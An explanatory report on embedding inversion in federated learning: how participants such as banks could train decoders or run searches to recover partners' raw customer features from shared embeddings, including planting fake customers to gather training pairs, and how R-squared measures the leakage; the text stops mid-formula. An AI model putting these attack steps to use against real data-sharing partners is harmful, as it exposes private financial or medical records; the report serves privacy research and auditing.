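# Embedding inversion in federated learning: recovering raw features from shared representations and measuring the recovery with R-squared

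## What do participants share in federated learning, and who could invert it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on the records of several organisations or devices while each keeps its own records private. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Google, which proposed it in 2016 for training across millions of mobile phones. Organisations such as banks and hospitals adopted it soon afterwards. It appeals on privacy grounds because raw data stay at their source, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the European Union's data protection authority, describes it this way in its *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025).

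Participants in federated learning must share some information outside their premises to learn jointly. In some forms of federated learning, they share an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a private record. Embedding inversion is the attempt to recover the record's values from its embedding. Whether anyone can attempt this depends on exactly what the participants send and who receives it.

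### Two ways of dividing the data

In horizontal federated learning, participants record the same features about different people. For example, three banks in different cities might all record balances, payments and late instalments, but have no customers in common. The usual protocol, federated averaging, runs in rounds. A server sends every bank the current model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each bank trains its copy of the model on its own customers and returns the changed parameters. The server averages the returned parameters, giving more weight to banks with more records, and starts the next round. Each bank therefore shares a model update that combines the influence of many customers. Once training ends, each bank has the complete model and can score a loan applicant without contacting anyone else.

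Vertical federated learning is used when participants hold different features for the same people. Suppose a bank and a retailer in the same town have many customers in common. The bank knows their incomes and repayments, and the retailer knows what they buy and when. The bank wants to use both kinds of information to predict defaults. Neither can run the complete model alone, because each lacks the other's inputs, so they divide the model between them and train it as follows.

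1. The partners find their common customers through private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that reveals the overlap between two lists and hides the rest.
2. For a batch of these customers, the retailer passes each record through its part of the model and sends the resulting embedding to the bank.
3. The bank combines the embedding with its own data, makes a prediction and compares it with the known outcome. It then returns a gradient, which indicates how each number in the embedding should change to reduce the error.
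4. The retailer uses the gradient to adjust its part of the model, and the next batch follows.

The bank is called the active party because it holds the outcomes the model has to predict, and the retailer is called a passive party.

In vertical federated learning, passive parties continue to share embeddings after training ends. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes a workflow in which the active party answers each new query by broadcasting the customer's identifier and requesting new embeddings from the passive parties. Each prediction therefore produces one embedding per passive party.

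Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, consider vertical federated learning more exposed than horizontal. What participants share supports this view. In the vertical arrangement, each embedding comes from a single pass over one record, whereas a horizontal update combines many records over several training steps. The vertical partners have also matched their customers beforehand, so the recipient knows whose record produced each embedding.

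### Encoder and embedding

The retailer's part of the model is an encoder, a network that turns raw features into an embedding. Raw features are the original values in a customer's record, such as amounts, times and counts. If each record has thirty values, the encoder's first layer computes many weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. The last layer might output 128 numbers, which form the embedding. The partner receives *z* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is the encoder, *x* is the record and *z* is the embedding.

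Training shapes the 128 numbers only to help the prediction. Unless the designers add a privacy term, training doesn't reward the encoder for discarding purchase amounts, and it pushes the encoder to keep them where they help predict defaults. In this example the embedding also contains more numbers than the record it came from, so an embedding isn't necessarily a compressed record. It may therefore retain purchase amounts even though its numbers look meaningless to a human reader, which is one reason people tend to regard them as safe.

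### How a graph neural network builds an embedding

In payment data, much of what makes an account suspicious is whom it deals with, and a table with one row per account leaves that out. A graph includes this information by representing accounts as nodes and the payments between them as edges. A graph neural network is an encoder that computes each node's embedding from that node's features and those of its neighbours.

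*A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) breaks the procedure into three steps: gather the neighbours' vectors, aggregate them into one, and pass the result through a learned update function. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) introduced a widely used version, GraphSAGE, in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*. In its simplest form, the aggregation is an average.

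In an invented example, an account makes three payments a day, averaging 200 euros each. Its neighbours are the three accounts it deals with, whose average payments are 100, 400 and 1,000 euros and which pay once, twice and six times a day. The averages over the neighbours are 500 euros and three payments a day. GraphSAGE places the account's own values next to these averages, giving (200, 3, 500, 3), and feeds this list through a layer of weighted sums and a non-linear function. The output is the account's new vector. In practice, the features would first be put on a common scale. Some other graph networks include the node's own vector in the average instead of keeping it separate.

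The network then repeats the procedure with the new vectors in place of the raw features. Each neighbour's vector now contains information about its own neighbours, so two rounds bring in information from two steps away and three rounds from three. Hamilton and colleagues used two rounds in their experiments. They also randomly sampled a fixed number of neighbours at each step, so that accounts with thousands of partners would not make the computation unmanageable.

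The payment graph extends beyond any one institution's records. Suppose the neighbour with the 1,000-euro payments has an account at another bank. The first bank can see the payments but not the other account's features, so it computes an average of 250 euros instead of the 500 that the full graph would give. Federated averaging does not fix this, because it distributes parameters and leaves each bank's graph incomplete.

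Institutions therefore exchange embeddings, and *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) describes a general protocol for doing so. Accounts connected to accounts at another institution are called boundary nodes. Before each round of averaging over neighbours, every institution sends its boundary nodes' current embeddings to a server and receives the embeddings of the outside accounts connected to them. It can then average over each account's full neighbourhood without seeing another institution's records. The embeddings sent before the first round are each computed from one account's features alone.

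A related case arises when several institutions have an account in common. Each institution sees only the account activity that passes through its own books, and computes an embedding from it. They can exchange these embeddings to combine their partial views. In *FedGraph-VASP*, Commey, Nkoom and colleagues (2026) built such a system for cryptocurrency businesses that want to detect money laundering jointly.

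### Who receives the embeddings, and what they know

Most of the research assumes an honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") adversary, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from whatever it receives. The assumption suits banks and other regulated firms, which have contracts to honour and reputations to lose. A malicious participant can go further, for instance by returning manipulated gradients that steer the victim's encoder towards more revealing embeddings, so whatever an honest-but-curious adversary can recover is a minimum for what a malicious one could. *From Risk to Resilience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that one well-known attack by a malicious server badly degrades the classifier that the partners are training. This may give the attacker away, whereas an honest-but-curious adversary leaves no such trace.

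Besides the embeddings themselves, three kinds of knowledge matter:

- **Encoder weights.** An adversary who has the encoder's parameters can compute the embedding of any record it likes. Researchers call this white-box access. In a grey-box attack the adversary has partial knowledge, for example of the network's architecture.
- **Query access.** Without the weights, the adversary may still be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. This is the usual black-box setting.
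- **Auxiliary data.** These are records the adversary already holds that resemble the victim's. Together with their embeddings they form the pairs from which an adversary can train a decoder, a second network that maps embeddings back to features.

How much of this an adversary has depends a good deal on its place in the system.

In vertical federated learning, the recipient is the active party or a central server. It sees every embedding and knows which customer each one belongs to. It does not normally have the weights, because each party keeps its part of the model private. Yu and colleagues observe that the bank can request a particular customer's embedding but cannot choose the purchase history that goes into the retailer's encoder. To get training pairs, it must learn the true purchases of some shared customers another way, such as from a leaked file or its own staff's receipts. This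 makes inversion harder but does not reliably prevent it. *BVFLMSP* (2026), which concerns a vertical system for predicting patients' survival, assumes that the server has such pairs and can train a decoder on them.

The weights don't always stay private either. Xu and colleagues mention that clients may transfer their encoders to the server after training so that it can evaluate the model. *PRIVEE* (2025) assumes that the active party has white-box access to the joint model, but its adversary works from the model's final confidence scores, which contain less information than the embeddings.

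Where institutions exchange embeddings of graph nodes, the other participants are better placed than the server to invert them. Under federated averaging, all participants train the same encoder, so each has its weights, except for the sender's latest local updates. Each also has thousands of its own accounts with the same columns. A curious bank can run these accounts through the encoder and get one pair of features and embedding per account to train a decoder, without sending any queries. The decoder would be less accurate if the bank's customers differ from the victim's, as they may. A server that can read the embeddings also has the weights but usually has no records. It could make up for that by colluding with a participant.

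An eavesdropper on the network is the weakest of the potential attackers. If the participants encrypt their messages properly, an outsider sees only ciphertext, and Commey and colleagues chose an encryption scheme that should withstand future quantum computers. But encryption in transit doesn't protect the embeddings from the intended recipient, who has to decrypt them to use them.

### Two other attacks with similar names

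Papers use different names for what this report calls embedding inversion. Yu and colleagues describe it as intermediate-result inversion, one of several ways to carry out a "feature inference attack". Xu and colleagues use the term "data reconstruction", which also covers attacks on model updates.

In gradient inversion, the attacker guesses a record, calculates the model update it would have caused, and adjusts the guess until the calculated update matches the real one. This is formally close to embedding inversion. Xu and colleagues write both as the search for an input *x̂* that minimizes the distance between *F*(*x̂*) and *F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) is the update in the horizontal case and the embedding in the vertical case. But gradient inversion takes place during training, and the update usually reflects a whole batch of records. For an attacker who sees only the averaged model, results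 get much worse as the number of participants and the batch size grow, according to Bourgerie and colleagues, although attacks on individual updates have reproduced training images down to the pixel. An embedding belongs to one record or one node, and in vertical systems the attacker can collect embeddings for as long as the model is in service. Because of these differences, results for one attack can't be used to estimate how well the other would work. Participants in the graph protocol described above send both model updates and embeddings, so they are open to both attacks.

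Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record, or a good part of it, and recovers no feature values. Learning that a person's record was included can still do harm, for example when the training data come from a clinic for a particular disease. Membership inference is hardly a concern between partners in vertical federated learning because, as Yu and colleagues note, matching the customers already discloses who is in the data. It remains a threat in graph systems, where the attacker may also try to find out whether two accounts were connected. Resistance to one of these attacks does not imply resistance to the others, so Commey and colleagues tested embedding inversion and membership inference separately.

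## How does an adversary learn to turn embeddings back into features?

If the bank holds both the purchase values and the embeddings of some customers, it can train a decoder to predict the thirty purchase values from the 128 numbers in the retailer's embedding. It can then run the decoder on customers whose purchases it does not know.

### Fitting a decoder

The procedure differs little from training any other network.

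1. The adversary gathers auxiliary records and the embedding of each. It puts the features on a common scale, so that amounts in euros do not swamp daily counts.
2. It sets some of these pairs aside.
3. It passes the remaining embeddings through the decoder, measures how far the outputs are from the true records, and adjusts the decoder's parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this many times.
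4. It tests the decoder on the pairs it set aside. A large decoder can memorise its training pairs, so only unseen pairs show whether it has learned something that carries over.
5. It applies the decoder to the embeddings it receives from the victim. Each one takes a single pass through the network.

Let *x*ⱼ be an auxiliary record, *z*ⱼ = *f*(*x*ⱼ) its embedding and *g* the decoder. With *n* training pairs, step 3 looks for the decoder that minimises

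(1/*n*) Σⱼ ‖*g*(*z*ⱼ) − *x*ⱼ‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over all features of a record.

Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, followed this procedure with image classifiers split between a small device and a server. The device runs the first layers and sends the result to the server, which, like the bank, receives an encoder's output for a single input. Their decoder had about two million parameters and was trained with twelve passes through 100,000 small photographs. On 1,000 photographs outside the training set, its reconstructions reached a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.559, where 1 means that two images are identical. The average of all images, which an adversary could submit without looking at any embedding, scored 0.145.

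### Why partial recoveries look averaged

Suppose half the customers with a certain embedding spend 100 euros per purchase and the other half spend 300. The decoder receives the same input for all of them, so it must give the same output. The output with the smallest average squared error is 200 euros, an amount that none of these customers spends.

The same holds in general. Let *m*(*z*) be the conditional mean, the average of all records that have the embedding *z*. The expected error of any decoder then splits into two parts:

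E‖*x* − *g*(*z*)‖² = E‖*x* − *m*(*z*)‖² + E‖*m*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)‖².

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, which is zero because the deviations of records from their own average cancel out. The first term on the right measures how much records with the same embedding differ, and no decoder can reduce it. The second term is zero only if the decoder outputs the conditional mean *m*(*z*), so training on squared error pushes the decoder towards that mean. For a yes/no feature coded as 1 and 0, the conditional mean is a probability, so an output of 0.8 means that about 80 per cent of customers with that embedding have the feature.

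Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, stated this result for images and called the conditional mean the "expected pre-image". Averaging many slightly different pictures blurs the details that vary, but what the pictures have in common, such as the position of a large object, stays sharp. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore took the amount of blur as a sign of how much detail the encoder had discarded.

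Blur in a reconstruction can come from a weak decoder as well as from an encoder that discards information. An encoder with 128 outputs may give every customer a different embedding, in which case the conditional mean is the customer's own record. But a real decoder has limited capacity and a limited number of training pairs, so it also averages over records whose embeddings are too similar for it to separate. A better decoder may therefore sharpen the result.

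The conditional mean also reflects what the decoder learned about records in general. In one experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox computed features from greyscale pictures and trained the decoder to output colour. The features held no colour information, yet the decoder often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly, though it left many people grey and sometimes chose a wrong colour. An adversary who recovers a plausible purchase amount may likewise have learned it from the auxiliary data rather than from the embedding. Telling which requires comparing the recovered amount with a guess made without the embedding.

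### Searching for a matching input

An adversary can also invert an embedding without training a decoder, by the same kind of search as in gradient inversion. It adjusts a candidate record *x′* to minimise

‖*f*(*x′*) − *z*‖² + *λ*Ω(*x′*).

The second term penalises implausible inputs, such as images with too much noise or records with negative amounts, and *λ* sets its weight. Without it, the search may return an implausible input that matches the embedding.

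This approach comes from attempts to understand neural networks. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) used it to find natural-looking images that match a given representation, to see what information the representation had kept.

The search minimises the mismatch between embeddings, while the decoder minimises the mismatch between records. In the example above, both 100 and 300 euros fit the embedding perfectly. If the search returns one of them at random, it is exactly right half the time and 200 euros off otherwise, so its average squared error is 20,000. The decoder answers 200 euros, which is always 100 euros off, so its squared error is 10,000. The decoder therefore does better on a score based on squared error, even where the search finds more customers' exact values.

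Dosovitskiy and Brox saw a similar pattern when they compared their decoder with a search method by Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi. The search produced sharper pictures, but the colours and positions were wrong when it worked from the deeper layers of the network. When the methods reconstructed images from a hand-designed summary of their edges, the decoder's error was 0.24 and the search's was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between two test images. The decoder also took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

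Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) conclude in the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* that neither family is always stronger. The search must be rerun for every record, so it suits an adversary with a few targets. The decoder requires data and computing time in advance but can then invert any number of embeddings with little computation, so it suits attacks on a vertical system that produces an embedding for every prediction. Some attacks combine the two. Vec2Text, an attack on text embeddings, trains a network to correct a candidate text and applies it repeatedly, querying the encoder each time to check how close the candidate's embedding is to the target embedding.

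The decoder outperformed the search throughout Hoefler and colleagues' experiments. When the device sent its complete output, the search reached an SSIM of 0.436 and the decoder 0.559. The gap was far larger when the device sent only the positions of its largest outputs, without their values. The search then reached 0.059 and the decoder 0.428. A list of positions gives the search little to adjust gradually, but a decoder can learn from examples which positions go with which pictures. The search method was fairly standard, and Hoefler and colleagues expect that better versions may narrow the gap.

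### How the attack depends on what the adversary knows

Fitting a decoder requires pairs, and an adversary's knowledge matters mostly for how many of them it can get.

An adversary with the encoder's weights, such as a bank in the graph systems described earlier, can make a pair from every suitable record it owns. It can also use the weights to compute how the embedding would change with each feature, which the search needs to adjust its candidate efficiently.

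Some systems use an encoder that anyone can download. In *Parametric Feature Transfer*, Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues (2024) examined clients that share features computed by such an encoder, a pre-trained image network. They trained a generative model on pairs of images and features from the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, then applied it to the features of test images. A generative model produces one plausible picture instead of an average, so its output looks sharp even where the details are invented.

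The reconstructions of the 90 best-matched test images reached an SSIM of 0.535. The most similar picture in the training set reached 0.500, so by this measure the features added little. The difference was clearer on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to compare two images and gives lower scores to more similar ones. The reconstructions scored 0.257, against 0.389 for the training pictures. Both comparisons use the true image to select the closest match, which a real adversary could not do.

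For training a decoder, query access is nearly as useful as having the weights, because the decoder needs only the encoder's outputs. The main obstacles are that the victim may limit the number of queries or notice them. Lacking the weights hinders the search more, because the adversary must use many queries to estimate what it could otherwise compute directly.

An adversary with neither weights nor query access must learn from whatever pairs of features and embeddings it can obtain. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Partitioned Attributes* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple way to create some. If the victim collects purchase histories, the adversary registers as a customer and buys things. It then knows these purchases exactly and receives their embeddings during normal training. Strictly speaking, this goes beyond honest-but-curious behaviour, although the adversary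 still follows the protocol.

*Model inversion attacks against collaborative inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) had already compared attackers with different knowledge. According to Zhou and colleagues, the paper used the search when the attacker knew the weights and a trained decoder when the attacker could obtain pairs. When the attacker could not make queries, the method first approximated the client's encoder. Later work on attacks without pairs shows that this approximation is the difficult part.

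### When the encoder keeps changing

During training, the victim updates its encoder after every batch, so a pair collected earlier may come from a different encoder than the one producing later embeddings. This matters most to an adversary with planted records, because each batch contains only a few of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested two responses. A static decoder trains on pairs from a single training iteration, so they all come from the same version of the encoder, but there may be too few of them. An adaptive decoder keeps training on new pairs over many iterations. This gives it more data, but it works only if what it learned about earlier versions of the encoder still applies to later ones.

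In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the adversary had planted 5 per cent of the records. On Purchase100, a dataset of customers' shopping histories, the victim held 300 yes/no attributes per customer. With 256 records per batch, the adaptive decoder found 99.8 per cent of the attributes whose true value was yes, and the static decoder found 99.2 per cent. On Adult, a set of census records, the static decoder did slightly better. It misidentified an attribute with fifteen possible values in 1.1 per cent of cases, compared with 1.6 per cent for the adaptive decoder. They suspect that the Adult batches differed too much from one another for the decoder to carry over between them, but they did not test this.

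The differences between the two decoders were small compared with what both recovered. The adaptive decoder's advantage was clearest when the adversary had planted few records, and the gap closed as the number grew. Larger batches generally helped the attack because they put more planted records through the same version of the encoder.

Two kinds of adversary largely avoid this problem. A bank that receives new encoder weights every round can re-encode its own records each time and train a new decoder on the full set. Once training has ended, the encoder stays fixed, so a partner in a vertical system can collect pairs for months and use them all.

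### Recovering features without any pairs

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, asked what an active party could learn if it never saw an embedding. They assumed that cryptography hides everything exchanged during the computation and reveals only the final prediction, which gives a probability (confidence score) for each class. The active party, a bank in their example, also knows the complete trained model and its own features. It has no records or statistics from the other party, though it may know the names and ranges of that party's features.

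For a simple model, the bank can just solve equations. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum *s*ₖ of all features for each class *k* and converts these sums into probabilities *v*ₖ. The conversion hides the sums themselves but preserves their differences:

ln *v*ₖ − ln *v*ₗ = *s*ₖ − *s*ₗ.

The bank knows the left-hand side, the weights and its own features. Each comparison of two neighbouring classes therefore gives it one linear equation in the unknown features, and a model with *c* classes gives *c* − 1 equations. If the equations are independent and there are no more unknowns than equations, the bank can solve for the features exactly.

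Luo and colleagues work through a case with three classes. The bank knows a customer's age and income, and it wants the deposit *d* and the number of online purchases *p* that a financial technology company has on file. Putting in the numbers gives

0.0003*d* + 0.01*p* = 2.434
−0.0002*d* + 0.03*p* = −1.511.

The solution is *d* = 8,011.8 and *p* = 3.046. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the small difference comes from rounding.

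They tested the method on four real datasets. The last column follows from the number of classes.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes | Unknown features recoverable exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit card | 30,000 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| Drive diagnosis | 58,509 | 48 | 11 | 10 |
| News popularity | 39,797 | 59 | 5 | 4 |

The error was zero whenever the number of unknown features stayed within this limit. Above the limit, infinitely many records fit the equations, and the method returns the one with the smallest values overall. On the drive diagnosis data, its estimates were still much better than random guessing.

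An embedding would give the bank far more equations than a handful of confidence scores would. Suppose the retailer's encoder had only one layer and the bank knew its weights. Each number in the embedding that the non-linear function had not set to zero would then give the bank a linear equation in the thirty purchase values. If thirty of the 128 numbers gave independent equations, the bank could solve for the whole record.

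Neural networks with several layers do not reduce to linear equations, so Luo and colleagues developed a second attack for them. The bank first collects the predictions for many customers, over a week or a month. It then trains a generator, a network that takes the bank's own features for a customer together with some random numbers and outputs a guess at the missing features. The bank feeds its own features and the guess into the joint model and compares the resulting prediction with the one it actually observed. The difference tells it how to adjust the generator. Written out, the generator *G* minimises

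(1/*n*) Σⱼ ℓ(*F*(*a*ⱼ, *G*(*a*ⱼ, *r*ⱼ)), *v*ⱼ) + Ω,

where *F* is the joint model, *a*ⱼ the bank's own features for customer *j*, *r*ⱼ the random numbers, *v*ⱼ the observed prediction and ℓ a measure of the difference. Ω penalises guesses that vary too wildly. The true values of the missing features appear nowhere in this objective, whereas a decoder needs them for every training pair.

The most detailed results concern logistic regression on the bank marketing data, with 40 per cent of the features hidden and all features scaled between 0 and 1. The generator's mean squared error was 0.1216, compared with 0.2459 for random guessing. The error rose to 0.2862 when the bank did without a generator and adjusted its guesses directly to fit the model's predictions. Many different records lead to the same prediction, and this method had no way to favour a plausible one.

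The generator halved the error of random guessing, but it reduced the error by only a quarter to a third compared with always answering 0.5. Luo and colleagues drew their random guesses from distributions centred on 0.5 with a variance of 0.083 or 0.063, and this variance adds directly to the error. Always answering 0.5 would therefore have given a lower error, about 0.16 to 0.18.

Luo and colleagues also showed that the improvement came from the bank's own features. When the generator received only random numbers, its error was 0.1705, about what the constant answer would give, because it had no information that distinguished one customer from another. The attack mainly exploits correlations between the two parties' features, such as that between income and deposits, and the features most closely correlated with the bank's own were the easiest to infer. The attack also improved as the bank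 accumulated more predictions, both on real data and on two synthetic datasets of 100,000 records each. Feature inference from confidence scores remains a concern in vertical federated learning, and *PRIVEE* is a recent defence against it.

*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studies an honest-but-curious server that runs the later layers of a network while a client runs the first ones. The server has labeled auxiliary records, but it cannot see or query the client's encoder, so it cannot compute the true embedding of any record.

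The server can train a stand-in for the client's encoder, using the auxiliary data to make it work well with the later layers, and then train a decoder on the stand-in's embeddings. In the experiments, this decoder failed on the client's embeddings, even though it inverted the stand-in's almost perfectly and the stand-in predicted labels about as well as the real encoder. Two encoders can serve the same prediction task and still represent the same features differently. Testing the decoder on held-out pairs of features and embeddings would not have revealed the problem, because those pairs would also have come from the stand-in.

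Zhu and colleagues overcame this by adding a discriminator, a third network that learns to distinguish the stand-in's embeddings from the client's real ones. The server trains the stand-in to produce embeddings that the discriminator can't distinguish from the client's and that are also useful for prediction. A second discriminator does the same for the decoder's output, so that reconstructions of the client's data look like real records. On CIFAR-10, with seven blocks of the network on the client's side, the mean squared error fell below 0.025, where earlier attacks of this kind had produced nothing useful. The attack also worked when the server knew only the size of the client encoder's inputs and outputs, not its architecture.

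An adversary needs auxiliary data to turn embeddings back into features. *GCA* (2026) argues that a server with only the embeddings cannot determine the inputs. A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose two retailers record the same purchases, one in euros and the other in cents, and their encoders differ only in that the second's first-layer weights are a hundred times smaller. Both retailers send exactly the same embeddings, so the server cannot tell from them which unit was used. It needs some outside knowledge of what the records look like, even if only the usual range of a purchase.

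### How much auxiliary data is enough?

Hoefler and colleagues studied the case in which the device sends only the positions of its largest outputs. They trained decoders on between 100 and 100,000 images, keeping the amount of training constant. With 100 images, the decoder reached an SSIM of 0.173, compared with 0.059 for the search. With 100,000 images, it reached 0.414.

The decoder trained on 100 images beat the search mainly because the search was weak. The average image has an SSIM of 0.145 without any attack, so the decoder had learned only slightly more than what a typical picture looks like. The comparison also doesn't carry over to complete embeddings, on which the search performs much better. The steady rise up to 100,000 images suggests that more data gives an adversary a real advantage, at least for photographs.

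An adversary may need fewer planted records for tables of customer data. Zhang and colleagues found more than 90 per cent of the yes attributes in Purchase100 by planting fewer than 1 per cent of the records, which is under 2,000 customers. A decoder that always answers yes would find all of them, but in a version with two victims and 1 per cent planted records, the decoder got only 5 to 7 per cent of all attributes wrong, which rules out that explanation. On the harder task of recognising which of 90 objects appeared in a picture, planting 5 per cent of the records was enough to find nearly half of the objects.

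The auxiliary records also have to resemble the victim's, though perhaps not very closely. Hoefler and colleagues trained a decoder on some classes of photographs and tested it on others. It scored 0.423 on the new classes and 0.405 on the familiar ones, so it did no worse on classes it hadn't seen. It had evidently learned how edges, textures and colours affect the encoder's output, and these are common to most photographs. But all the classes came from the same collection, with the same image size and preparation. A bank that trains a decoder on its private customers and attacks the embeddings of another bank's business clients would face a larger difference, since both the amounts and the relationships between features may change.

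## What does R-squared say about a reconstruction?

A decoder returns a number for every feature even if it has learned nothing, so an auditor must compare its output with the true values to find out what leaked. This comparison usually starts with the mean squared error (MSE). R-squared compares this error with the variance of the true values.

### Calculating both for five customers

Take one feature, such as a customer's average purchase. Let *x*ⱼ be the true value for customer *j*, *x̂*ⱼ the decoder's reconstruction and *x̄* the average of the true values. For *n* customers,

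MSE = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)²

R² = 1 − Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)² / Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)².

The denominator is the squared error of answering *x̄* for everyone. Here are five invented customers, with amounts in euros and an average of 300:

| True amount | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared error of answering 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 260 | 25,600 | 40,000 |
| 200 | 240 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 320 | 400 | 0 |
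| 400 | 380 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 300 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **68,000** | **100,000** |

The MSE is 68,000 / 5 = 13,600. The normalised MSE is 68,000 / 100,000 = 0.68, so R-squared is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

R-squared is 1 if every reconstruction is exact, 0 if the decoder does no better than predicting the average, and negative if it does worse, with no lower limit. The documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* gives an example in which the true values are 1, 2 and 3, the predictions are 3, 2 and 1, and the score is −3. But an adversary who noticed the reversal could subtract each prediction from 4 and recover all three values, so a negative score doesn't prove that nothing leaked. Similarly, *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) describes an attack on a trained model that recovers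 a picture without determining its sign. The attacker can then easily choose between the picture and its negative.

MSE can't be compared across features because it depends on their units. If the retailer recorded the same purchases in cents, the MSE would be 136 million instead of 13,600, while R-squared would still be 0.32. Suppose the five customers make 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 purchases a day, and the decoder reconstructs these counts with an MSE of 1.9. The variance of the counts is only 2, so R-squared is 0.05 and the decoder has recovered almost nothing, even though the MSE is far smaller than 13,600.

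The result can change with how the MSE is normalised and the order of the function's inputs. Not all researchers divide the MSE by the variance. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues divide it by the average squared value, which equals the variance only if the feature averages zero. For the five purchases, this gives 13,600 / 110,000 = 0.12 instead of 0.68, which makes the reconstruction look far better than it is. If an auditor swaps the true values and the reconstructions when calling the function, R-squared for the five customers becomes −4.67.

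The average in the denominator can also come from different data. In *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), which forecasts investment, the difference in R-squared between two models was 0.047 with the test data's average and 0.067 with the training data's. The average of the adversary's auxiliary data is the more realistic choice, because the adversary doesn't know the average for the victim's customers.

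### What a score of 0.32 means

Commey and colleagues reported an R-squared of 0.32 for the embeddings in their system. This means that the adversary's squared error was 32 per cent lower than it would have been from always guessing the average. It does not mean that the adversary recovered 32 per cent of the data or got 32 per cent of the values right.

The square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in euros, which is easier to picture than squared euros. This error falls by only 17.5 per cent, because √0.68 is about 0.825. For the five customers, it falls from 141 to 117 euros. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, call this quotient, here 0.825, the reconstruction ratio. It equals 1 when an attack does no better than guessing the average and falls towards 0 as the reconstruction improves.

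R-squared can also be turned into an amount of information, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the feature follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), an embedding that allows a given R-squared must contain at least

−½ log₂(1 − R²)

bits about it. For 0.32 this is about 0.28 bits.

| R-squared | Fall in squared error | Fall in typical error | Minimum information, Gaussian feature |
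|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 5% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.32 | 32% | 17.5% | 0.28 bits |
| 0.50 | 50% | 29% | 0.50 bits |
| 0.75 | 75% | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 3.32 bits |

Suppose an adversary learns only whether a Gaussian feature is above or below its average. With that one bit, the adversary can reach an R-squared of 0.64, which is twice a score of 0.32.

The formula follows from three inequalities. Write *I*(*x*; *z*) for the information that the embedding *z* contains about the feature *x*, and *h* for differential entropy, a measure of how uncertain a continuous quantity is. Then

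*I*(*x*; *z*) ≥ *I*(*x*; *x̂*) ≥ *h*(*x*) − *h*(*x* − *x̂*) ≥ *h*(*x*) − ½ log₂(2πe · MSE).

1. The decoder computes *x̂* from *z*, so *x̂* can't contain more information about *x* than *z* does.
2. The information in *x̂* is the uncertainty about *x* minus the uncertainty that remains once *x̂* is known. What remains is at most the uncertainty of the error *x* − *x̂*.
3. Among all errors with the same mean square, a Gaussian error is the most uncertain, and its entropy is ½ log₂(2πe · MSE).

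If *x* is Gaussian with variance *σ*², then *h*(*x*) = ½ log₂(2πe*σ*²). Subtracting ½ log₂(2πe·MSE) gives ½ log₂(*σ*²/MSE) = −½ log₂(1 − R²). Cairney-Leeming and colleagues use the same steps in the opposite direction. They limit how much information a trained model reveals, then calculate the minimum error of any attack.

The Gaussian condition matters because a feature spread evenly between two limits is about 0.25 bits less uncertain than a Gaussian feature with the same variance. For such a feature, the argument guarantees only about 0.02 bits at an R-squared of 0.32. For yes/no features and whole numbers, differential entropy isn't finite, so the formula fails. Bourne and Allison avoid this by adding a little artificial noise to the data in their calculation and then subtracting its effect.

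Even where the condition holds, 0.28 bits is a minimum, because it comes from one decoder and a better one might extract more from the embedding.

The bits add up across features if the features are independent. Recovering thirty independent Gaussian features, each with an R-squared of 0.32, requires at least 8.3 bits in total. If the thirty features were copies of one another, 0.28 bits would be enough for all of them. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues find the same dependence in their setting. When data vary in only a few independent directions, how much a model may reveal before accurate reconstruction becomes possible depends on the number of those directions.

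### R-squared and squared correlation

Pearson's correlation coefficient *r* measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. Its square is often called R-squared too. *Quantitative Structure–Reactivity Relationships for Synthesis Planning*, a chemistry paper, notes that there seems to be no universal convention and recommends always specifying which quantity is meant.

For the five customers *r* is 0.635, so *r*² is 0.40, while R-squared is 0.32. The exact relation is

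R² = *r*² − (*r* − *s*ₓ̂/*s*ₓ)² − (*b*/*s*ₓ)²,

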